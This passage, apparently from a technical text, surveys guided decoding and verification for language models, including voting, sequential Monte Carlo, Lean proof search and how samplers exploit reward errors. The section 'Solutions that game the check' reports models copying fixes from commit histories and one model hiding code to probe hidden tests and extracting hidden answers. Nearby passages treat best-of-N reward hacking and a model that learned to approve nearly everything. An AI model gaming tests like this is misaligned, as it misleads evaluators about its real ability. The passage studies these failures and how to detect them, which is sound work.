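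Majority voting samples N solutions independently from the base model and submits the most common final answer, so it needs neither an answer key nor a model to score the solutions. It can work even when most solutions are wrong. If 30% of solutions reach the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost certainly win when N is large. But if 35% of solutions make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, increasing N makes that answer more likely to win.

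Voting also needs a way to recognise equivalent answers, since 1/2 and 0.5 would otherwise be counted as different answers. Voting is of little use for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely have the same text.

With a critic, the system can use weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer instead of counting those solutions. In the following made-up example, eight solutions reach three different answers.

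| Answer | Number of solutions | Critic's scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting selects 18, weighted voting selects 24, and best-of-N selects 30. A single solution that the critic scores too highly affects weighted voting less than best-of-N.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Both kinds of voting use only finished solutions, so they spend computation on drafts that went wrong early. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) resample the drafts while the base model is still generating them. They train a critic on solutions from the base model, using Zhao and colleagues' contrastive method, to predict whether a draft's final answer will match the answer key. This training needs no human labels for individual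 steps.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) usually weights a draft by its new value divided by its old one. Feng and colleagues use the square root of this ratio because it reduces the variance of the later weights when the base model writes the next step unguided. To minimise that variance, a prefix's share of the drafts should be proportional to its base probability times the square root of its expected squared reward. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the expected squared reward is the prefix's value.

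For example, if two equally common prefixes have values of 0.64 and 0.04, the usual weights give the first 16 times as many copies as the second, while the square roots give it only four times as many. The final weights correct for this by dividing the reward by the square root of the last value, so a success from the weaker prefix counts four times as much as one from the stronger prefix. The answers keep their correct total weights on average, and the weaker prefix has more chances to succeed. In a test on MATH500, the square root also gave better results than the plain value.

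Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llemma-7B and DeepSeek-7B on worked solutions and used the resulting models as base models. For each problem, the system generated 240 solutions in groups of 40. It left the first 50 tokens unguided and resampled at most five times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
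|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Majority voting | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Weighted voting, critic for finished solutions | 78.7 | 43.0 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Weighted voting, critic with human step labels | 73.6 | 43.2 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Weighted voting, critic with automatic step labels | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| Twisted SMC, majority voting | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
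| Twisted SMC, weighted voting | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

On MATH500, majority voting alone adds about 22 points to the greedy score with either model. Twisted SMC with weighted voting adds another 5.2 points with Llemma and 8.0 with DeepSeek. About 3 of these points come from better solutions, because twisted SMC leads by that much even when all votes count equally. The rest comes from weighting the votes. The table doesn't show results for weighting independently drawn solutions with the same critic, so some of that gain might be possible without SMC.

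Feng and colleagues also compared ways of combining step scores. When the scores were predictions of success, using only the last one worked best, the minimum was worse, and the product did badly because it favours short solutions. With the critic trained on human labels, the minimum worked best and the product was nearly as good. This supports the earlier advice to choose the combination based on what the critic's labels measure.

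Twisted SMC takes longer than you would expect from the number of tokens it generates. Steps differ in length, so drafts that finish a step early have to wait for the longest step to finish before the system can resample. Feng and colleagues suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens instead.

### Particle filtering with a process reward model

Puri and colleagues use SMC, also called particle filtering, with an existing process reward model, so developers do not have to train a critic for each base model. Their system runs the SMC loop described earlier one solution step at a time, but resamples the drafts in proportion to the exponential of their current scores. It can copy or drop finished drafts in later rounds but does not extend them.

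Suppose four drafts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives them shares of 34%, 28%, 21% and 17%. A beam search that keeps the two best drafts would always discard the last one, but this method drops it only 47% of the time.

The weights favor high-scoring drafts more strongly over several rounds, because the system does not divide by the previous score. If one draft keeps a score of 0.9 and another stays at 0.4, the first has an advantage of exp(0.5), or 1.65, in every round. After five rounds, its advantage is a factor of about 12. In the SMC procedure described earlier, a draft whose score does not change gets no further advantage. This form of particle filtering therefore does not target the base model's distribution conditioned on success, and an early overestimate by the critic increases a draft's weight again in each round that it persists.

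Puri and colleagues used 100 MATH500 problems to compare the ways of combining step scores described earlier. Adding drafts raised accuracy most when the process reward model scored all the steps as a single block.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the critic and a budget of 64 drafts. DVTS, the strongest alternative, runs several separate beam searches so that they do not all end up with the same opening. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of solutions with the same answer. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

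| Base model | One greedy solution | Best-of-N | Weighted best-of-N | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering was the best method with every base model, but its lead over DVTS fell from 6.8 and 8.7 points with the two general-purpose Llama models to 2.0 and 1.6 with the two mathematical models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved only one or two more than DVTS with each of the four models. With the two Llama models, DVTS also needed 4 and 16 times as many drafts to match particle filtering with eight drafts.

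The improvement in the Llama models is less useful because a specialised model did better without guidance. Guided Llama-3.1-8B solved 74.4% of the problems with 64 drafts and a seven-billion-parameter critic, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 79.6% with a single answer. A builder with enough memory for the critic therefore has reason to check first whether a specialised model of the same size solves the problems by itself.

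Puri and colleagues report that guided Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 87.0% on MATH500, matching o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. On the harder AIME 2024, however, o1-preview solved 12 problems and the guided model solved seven, so the equal MATH500 scores do not mean that guidance made the small model as capable.

Puri and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, separate runs of 16 drafts each generally did better than a single large run. Repeating the whole procedure while keeping one draft from the previous round had no clear advantage over a single run with the same budget. Base-model temperatures between 0.4 and 1.0 gave similar results. These comparisons used only 100 problems and one small model, so they are a starting point for tuning.

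All these results are averages over problems. In the per-problem comparison by Golowich and colleagues described earlier, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. With 100 runs per method, the difference in accuracy on a single problem has a standard error of up to 0.07, so the experiment can rule out frequent large losses but not small ones. It also covers only one small base model and one critic.

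### How a proof assistant checks each step

A formal proof allows a stricter check. In the proof assistant Lean, the user states a theorem in a formal language and proves it with tactics, small programs that each carry out one logical move. After each tactic, Lean lists the remaining goals and the assumptions available for each. Together, the tactics build a proof term, which is a complete record of the argument. A small program called the kernel checks this term against Lean's logical rules.

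A search program can run each proposed tactic immediately and discard any that fail. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, accepts a tactic only if it runs without an error, produces a well-formed piece of proof, and does not use `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. The system temporarily fills any other open goals with a private placeholder, so this check covers only the current tactic, and Lean's kernel still has to verify the finished proof.

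Other systems have a language model write the whole proof before Lean checks it, which amounts to filtering with an exact checker. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) points out that such a model has to work out for itself which goals remain after each tactic. But an ordinary language model can write whole proofs without adaptation, whereas a step-by-step prover needs specially prepared training data and a close connection to Lean.

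A step that Lean accepts can still be useless. For example, one valid way to prove that a ≤ c is to choose a number b and prove both a ≤ b and b ≤ c. If b is badly chosen, at least one of these new goals is false, and the search cannot succeed from there. Lean's check shows only that the step is valid, so a learned value function is needed to predict whether the new goals have a short proof.

### A three-step search with values

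Hubert and colleagues give AlphaProof a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the critic's value estimates the negative of the number of tactics still needed. When a tactic produces several independent goals, all of them need a proof, and the value is that of the goal with the longest remaining proof. AlphaProof's value differs from the value in the exact next-token rule, which is an expected reward under the base model. The search looks for one short proof and does not try to sample proofs with the correct probabilities.

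In Lean, the theorem `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` means that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Suppose a network proposes the simple tactics in the following table, whose values are made up.

| Goal | Tactic | Result in Lean | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` | `intro h` | Assumes `P ∧ Q` under the name `h`; goal `Q ∧ P` | −2.1 |
| `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` | `by_contra h` | Assumes the theorem is false; goal is a contradiction | −4.3 |
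| `Q ∧ P` | `constructor` | Two goals, `Q` and `P` | −1.0 and −1.2 |
| `Q ∧ P` | `exfalso` | Goal is a contradiction | −8.0 |
| `Q ∧ P` | `left` | Error | – |
| `Q` | `exact h.2` | Goal proved | 0 |
| `P` | `exact h.1` | Goal proved | 0 |

At the first step, each tactic subtracts 1 from its total, so the totals are −3.1 for `intro h` and −5.3 for `by_contra h`. The search continues with `intro h`. At the second step, Lean rejects `left`, which works for statements of the form "Q or P". Lean accepts `exfalso`, because a contradiction would prove anything, but no contradiction follows from P and Q in general. The critic gives `exfalso` a low value, which steers the search away from it. `constructor` has a total of −1 − 1.2 = −2.2, so the search chooses it.

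At the third step, the two parts of `h` prove the two goals. The search then replaces the estimates with exact values. Each of the last two goals needed one tactic, so its value is −1. The value before `constructor` is −2, and the value of the theorem is −3. The proof contains four tactics, but the last two are on separate branches, so only one of them counts toward the theorem's value.

Counting only the longest branch rewards tactics that divide the work evenly. Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two parts that together need ten more tactics. The total is −6 if each part needs five, but −10 if one needs nine and the other needs one. Counting the tactics on all branches would give −11 in both cases.

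A real search explores many branches and returns to some of them, choosing between them much as the planning-guided decoding for code described earlier does. If the critic wrongly gave `exfalso` a high value, the search would waste time on it, but Lean would still reject any false proof. In informal mathematics, the same kind of error can lead the system to submit a wrong answer.

Proof searches also have to avoid repeating work. In one run of NanoProof, 32% of the search positions had fewer tactics to try than intended because the network had proposed duplicates. Kripner and Straka limited how many proposals could start with the same token, which raised the share of proved theorems by 2.0 percentage points when the search was short. The system also discarded the 18% of otherwise valid tactics that led back to an earlier goal on the same path.

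### AlphaProof and later provers

AlphaProof is only partly a decoding method, because much of its ability comes from training. Hubert and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter network on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. It then learned from its own attempts to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had produced from about one million problems in ordinary language. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on easier or related versions before trying again, which changes its weights for that problem.

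The table shows how its results improve as the average computation per problem increases. Computation is measured in days, hours or minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. MiniF2F consists mostly of school competition problems. The second set contains past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the third comes from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | MiniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
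|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Extending the search 360-fold, to 12 hours, adds 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. Training on variants for 500 days adds a further 14.6 and 16.7 points, respectively, but takes a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Longer search therefore helps, but it is unlikely to replace a stronger network.

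At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two or three days on variants of each one. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point below gold. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Several of these problems asked for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, as well as a proof, and no answer key was available. Hubert and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then searched for full proofs of the rest. The language model only had to include the right answer among its guesses, because the proof assistant could confirm which one was correct.

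Later provers did better on competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle system performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Aristotle combines a tree search over formal proofs with informal reasoning. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Numina-Lean-Agent helped two experts formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a research-level result.

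These results do not show how much a learned critic contributes. Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, solved 88.1% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, and Seed-Prover, which relies heavily on feedback from Lean, solved 99.6%. BFS-Prover, which searches step by step without a learned critic, solved 72.95%. Its developers argue that a simple tree search can beat a more elaborate one when the network that proposes tactics is strong enough. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether this also holds when the search has a learned critic and can work on separate goals independently.

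NanoProof makes this question easier to study because its data, code and weights are public. It solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. It scores far below the strongest provers, but they usually start from large pretrained models, while NanoProof learned from scratch. Published scores come from different versions of MiniF2F and different search budgets, so small differences between provers mean little.

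### What a checked proof guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the statement. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) concludes that AlphaProof's proofs are as reliable as the axioms. This conclusion is reasonable for the logic of a proof if the kernel is sound and has checked the whole proof without extra assumptions.

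The programs around the kernel can have bugs. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, a tool that lets other software run Lean interactively, accepted some invalid proofs. They fixed the problem and rechecked every final proof as a standalone Lean file. Any system that rewards accepted proofs should recheck them this way and list the axioms each proof depends on, to catch gaps and added assumptions.

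A valid proof may prove the wrong thing, because the formal statement can differ from what the user meant. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so "1/x is never 0 for a real number x" is false when x = 0. A user who forgot to require that x is not zero could receive a valid disproof even though the claim they meant is true. Lean can also prove statements that are false in ordinary arithmetic. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although the usual answer is −1.

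Errors of this kind matter little for training because, as Hubert and colleagues explain, even an unfaithful translation gives AlphaProof a valid problem to practise on. But when a user wants an answer to a particular question, the translation has to be right. Human translators make mistakes too. MiniF2F contained formalisation errors that researchers later corrected, and AlphaProof's score comes from a corrected version.

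Some of these errors are easy to find before the main search. A builder can search briefly for a disproof, which may reveal a missing condition, and for a contradiction among the assumptions, which would make any conclusion provable. A surprisingly short proof is another reason to reread the statement. None of these tests can establish that the statement has the intended meaning, so someone who understands both the problem and Lean should compare the formal statement with the original problem, including the definitions behind the symbols.

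## When sampling exploits errors in the reward

A proof assistant almost never accepts an invalid proof, although the formal statement it checks may not be the one the user meant. Test suites, answer comparisons and learned rewards make more mistakes. A sampler that keeps high-scoring outputs also keeps those whose scores are mistakenly high.

### How false positives limit accuracy

Suppose 5% of a base model's drafts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct draft and 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 drafts, it accepts 500 correct ones and 475 wrong ones, so only 51% of the accepted drafts are correct. If half the drafts are correct, the same checker accepts 5,000 correct ones and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted drafts are correct.

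Drawing more outputs does not raise these percentages. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N outputs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, t the share of right drafts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. The chance that a draft is both right and accepted is a = t · p, and the chance that the checker accepts a draft at all is s = a + f · (1 − p). The system then submits a right answer with probability

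(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, the share of accepted drafts that are correct, does not depend on N. The second factor, the chance of at least one accepted draft, approaches 1 as N grows. In the 5% example, 50 draws include a correct draft 92% of the time, but the system submits a correct answer only 51% of the time.

Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers. The checkers in the following table accept every right draft.

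| Drafts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if the checker accepts 5% of wrong drafts | Most wrong drafts the checker can accept if 95% of accepted answers are to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.05% |

Rejecting correct drafts also does more harm when the checker accepts some wrong ones. If it never accepts a wrong draft, rejecting half the correct ones only doubles the average number of draws needed. In the 5% example, rejecting half the correct drafts lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 51% to 34%.

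### Redrawing until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave early evidence of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests and ran them on the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites. Programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so resampling against the original tests could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many samples were drawn.

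The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

Iyengar's later measurements seem to conflict with those of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Iyengar measured how many wrong programs pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measured how many passing programs are wrong. In Iyengar's measurements, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. At these rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A strong model's mistakes are probably closer to a correct program, so tests that cover few cases miss more of them.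 A builder who changes the base model should therefore measure the checker's error rates again.

False positives also become more common as a system keeps redrawing, because programs for the easy problems pass first, leaving the hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. It assumes that 58% of the problems are easy and that Llama solves them on 87% of draws. The other 42% are hard, and Llama solves them on 13% of draws. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the chances at each draw if all earlier draws failed the tests.

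| Draw | Problem is hard | Right program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the third draw does more harm than good, so the system should give up after two. If a wrong answer is twice as bad, the system should give up after one. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, extra draws never lower the expected result.

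Stroebl and colleagues also used real samples to calculate the best number of draws. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With smaller penalties, it varied widely between models, for reasons they could not identify.

### Why a learned score can get worse with more drafts

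A 0/1 checker treats all accepted drafts alike, whereas best-of-N with a learned reward submits the draft with the highest score. In a hypothetical example, 10% of drafts are right and score 0.9, one in a thousand is wrong but scores 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. This reward is accurate on average, with a mean squared error of 0.002.

The next table compares best-of-N with a checker that accepts any score above 0.5 and submits an accepted draft at random.

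| Drafts | Right answers with the 0/1 checker | Right answers with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 50 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% |

Both methods use the same scores, but best-of-N always picks an overrated draft if there is one. Its accuracy peaks at about 44 drafts and then falls towards zero, while the checker's accuracy stays at its limit.

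In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove, under fairly general assumptions, that the true reward from best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. If the reward rises before it falls, there is one best N to search for.

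Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal sampler. Once N is large enough, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the reward's mean squared error over the base model's outputs. C is the coverage ratio averaged over the ideal sampler's outputs. The first term reflects the risk of drawing no good output, and the second reflects the risk of choosing an overrated one. Quadrupling N cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows roughly with the square root of N.

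### A more cautious selection rule

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives each draft the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The rule sets λ so that the average weight is 1, then uses rejection sampling to choose an output according to these weights. As with the exponential target, a smaller β makes the choice depend more on the reward. But the weights rise linearly with the score, so a slightly higher score adds only a little weight.

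In the example above, with β = 0.05, a correct draft has a weight of 9.9 and an overrated one 11.9. The rule submits an overrated draft about 1.2% of the time, however large N becomes. At β = 0.001, the rate rises to 11%, and at β = 0.0001 the rule chooses only overrated drafts. The protection therefore depends on choosing β well, and the best value depends on the reward's error and on coverage, which a builder may not know.

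Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed β, the rule's performance never falls below a certain level as N grows. They also prove that no selection method can fully make up for a poor reward, because in the worst case the shortfall is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²).

The rule was tested on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and four reward models. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model with a budget of 8,192 drafts. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.

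| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 drafts was worse than using no reward at all. With the two largest reward models, using the cautious rule instead of best-of-N made little difference. The comparison favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but left N fixed for best-of-N. Across all their tasks, many of the differences were not statistically significant. They suspect the reason is that answers in these tasks are simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal in that case.

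The reward stays fixed during decoding, so the sampler can only find errors that are already there, whereas training can create new ones. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own judgments of its answers. The score it gave itself rose, but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. They attribute this to the model learning to approve nearly everything.

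### Weak and wrong tests for code

The false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand show how little a thin test suite may check. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen-6B also rounded each number down, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. A program from Code Llama 7B sorted number words such as "three" and "one" but dropped repeats. Other programs were too slow for large inputs.

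Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each, a model must fix a reported problem and pass tests written for the original developer's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour the description did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

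The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. The flawed tasks amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. The audit is also weak evidence of how often the tests accept wrong solutions, since that fault makes a task easier to pass and so less likely to be chosen.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited its 731 public tasks too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Software agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

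The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agents identified this as the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). So even a careful review may miss many false positives.

Overly strict tests can make a sampler look better than it is. Suppose a hidden test requires a function name that only one in ten correct solutions happens to use. A system that can run this test on 30 correct solutions will find a match 96% of the time. It will score far higher than a single draft would, even though its solutions are no better.

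### Solutions that game the check

Some models also pass tests without doing the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more serious case in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

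METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
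| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

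METR did not test guided decoding, but its findings suggest why a sampler could make cheating more common. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts solve a task honestly and 1% pass by exploiting the check. If the sampler accepts only drafts that pass, exploits rise from 1% of all drafts to a third of the accepted ones. A detector that catches 90% of the exploits would reduce this share to about 5%.

These exploits differ from ordinary false positives because the model can search for weaknesses in the check. An error rate measured on one model may therefore underestimate the rate for the next model, or for the same model with more tools.

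### Detecting the problem

One sign that sampling is exploiting errors in the reward is that, as the number of outputs grows, the score keeps rising on the tests that guide the search but levels off or falls on tests the search cannot use. To check for this, a developer can draw 64 outputs for each problem once, then simulate smaller budgets with random subsets of 1, 4 and 16.

Holding back tests leaves fewer to guide the search, and tests from the same author may miss the same errors. If every test for the list problem uses whole numbers, splitting the tests into two groups will not expose the rounding error. Readers cannot apply this check to published results when it is unclear which tests guided the search, as with the HumanEval scores of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues.

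Reading accepted answers can reveal mistakes that none of the tests cover. If an expert finds no errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The sample should come from the system running with its intended number of drafts, since a smaller number may hide the problem. Reading the answers takes a lot of expert time, and the expert can still miss subtle bugs.

### Reducing the damage

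Stronger tests are the most direct remedy. In the example where 5% of drafts are right, if the tests accept 1% of wrong drafts instead of 5%, the share of accepted drafts that are right rises from 51% to 84%. Even if the new tests also reject a fifth of the right drafts, that share is still 81%. Writing and running the tests takes time, and each new test can be wrong.

Varied checks are more useful than repeated ones. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. The vote raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 4.8 percentage points with 64 drafts. It made almost no difference on MATH500, because at least six of the eight available judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

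Limiting N prevents the worst over-optimisation of a learned reward, but also loses correct answers that would have appeared only after many draws. Choosing the limit requires problems with known answers. Iyengar's planning method uses a small labelled sample, typically with 8 to 64 outputs per problem, to choose the number of drafts, the models and the amount of checking. In each setting tested, some version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

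How strict the filter should be also depends on N. When a software agent made one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, filtering its answers with a learned checker lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The checker rejected some correct fixes, and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold was worthwhile.

A builder can also reduce the reward's weight by using soft best-of-N, a larger β or the cautious rule of Huang and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues offer a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, but it needs outputs with both reward scores and true scores. Reducing the weight also reduces the benefit where the reward is right. In tests on robot-control models, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that no single setting of soft best-of-N was best for both safety and task success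 under every type of reward error.

Another option is to distrust unfamiliar outputs, because a learned reward is more likely to be wrong on them. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a method based on this idea kept improving as N grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined. The risk is that such a method may also distrust correct but unusual solutions.

Finally, the system can abstain. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so the system should withhold an accepted answer that has a 51% chance of being right. Abstaining leaves more of the hard problems unanswered, and it works only if the builder can estimate the chance of being right separately for easy and hard problems. An average over both could be above 80% even when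 most of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong.

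## Comparing guided decoding with plain sampling and with training

A guided system generates far more text than it returns, so it should do better than a single answer from plain sampling. A fair comparison gives plain sampling the same computation and the same reward. Training the model on that reward instead moves most of the computation to before anyone uses the system.

### Counting the full cost

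The count should include every generated token (including discarded drafts and lookahead), every token a critic reads, and every run of the checker. Waiting time should be reported separately, because it depends on how much of the work can run in parallel.

Suppose a system uses SMC with 16 drafts to write a 512-token program in eight blocks of 64 tokens. After each of the first seven blocks, the base model completes every draft twice, and the system tests the results. Each completion takes 448 tokens after the first block and 64 fewer after each later block. For one draft, that adds up to 1,792 tokens with one completion per block, or 3,584 with two.

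| | 16 plain samples | 16 drafts with lookahead | 128 plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in drafts | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Tokens in lookahead | 0 | 57,344 | 0 |
| All generated tokens | 8,192 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Test runs | 16 | 240 | 128 |
| Tokens written one after another | 512 | 2,304 | 512 |

The matching baseline is therefore best-of-128. On a problem with a pass rate of 2%, 16 plain samples include a correct program 28% of the time, and 128 samples include one 92% of the time. A guided system that solved this problem in 60% of runs would look better than best-of-16 but worse than best-of-128.

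The last row assumes that the hardware can run all the sequences at once. If it can run only 32 at a time, the 128 plain samples need four batches, or 2,048 sequential tokens, and the two methods take about the same time.

Selective lookahead takes less compute, but the amount varies from problem to problem. *Sampling for Quality* uses lookahead only when attempting to rewrite a duplicate draft. Halfway through the 512-token program, one such attempt generates a new block and four continuations. If the continuations run to the end of the program, the attempt takes 1,088 tokens, about as many as two complete programs. The system should log these tokens, because their number can't be worked out from the number of drafts.

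A critic can require more computation than the model it guides, as in the earlier example of DeBERTa and GPT-2 Large. But the critic can read many tokens at once, so the difference in waiting time is smaller.

Time per step can also be misleading when methods take different numbers of steps. Geuter and colleagues report that, on three sets of mathematics problems, GSI with 16 candidates took 0.88 seconds per reasoning step, 23% less than the 1.14 seconds for soft best-of-N with the large model. But GSI's answers averaged 13.9 steps instead of 11.8, so the saving per answer was only about 9%. With 64 candidates, the saving was 26% per step and about 3% per answer.

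### Matching the baselines

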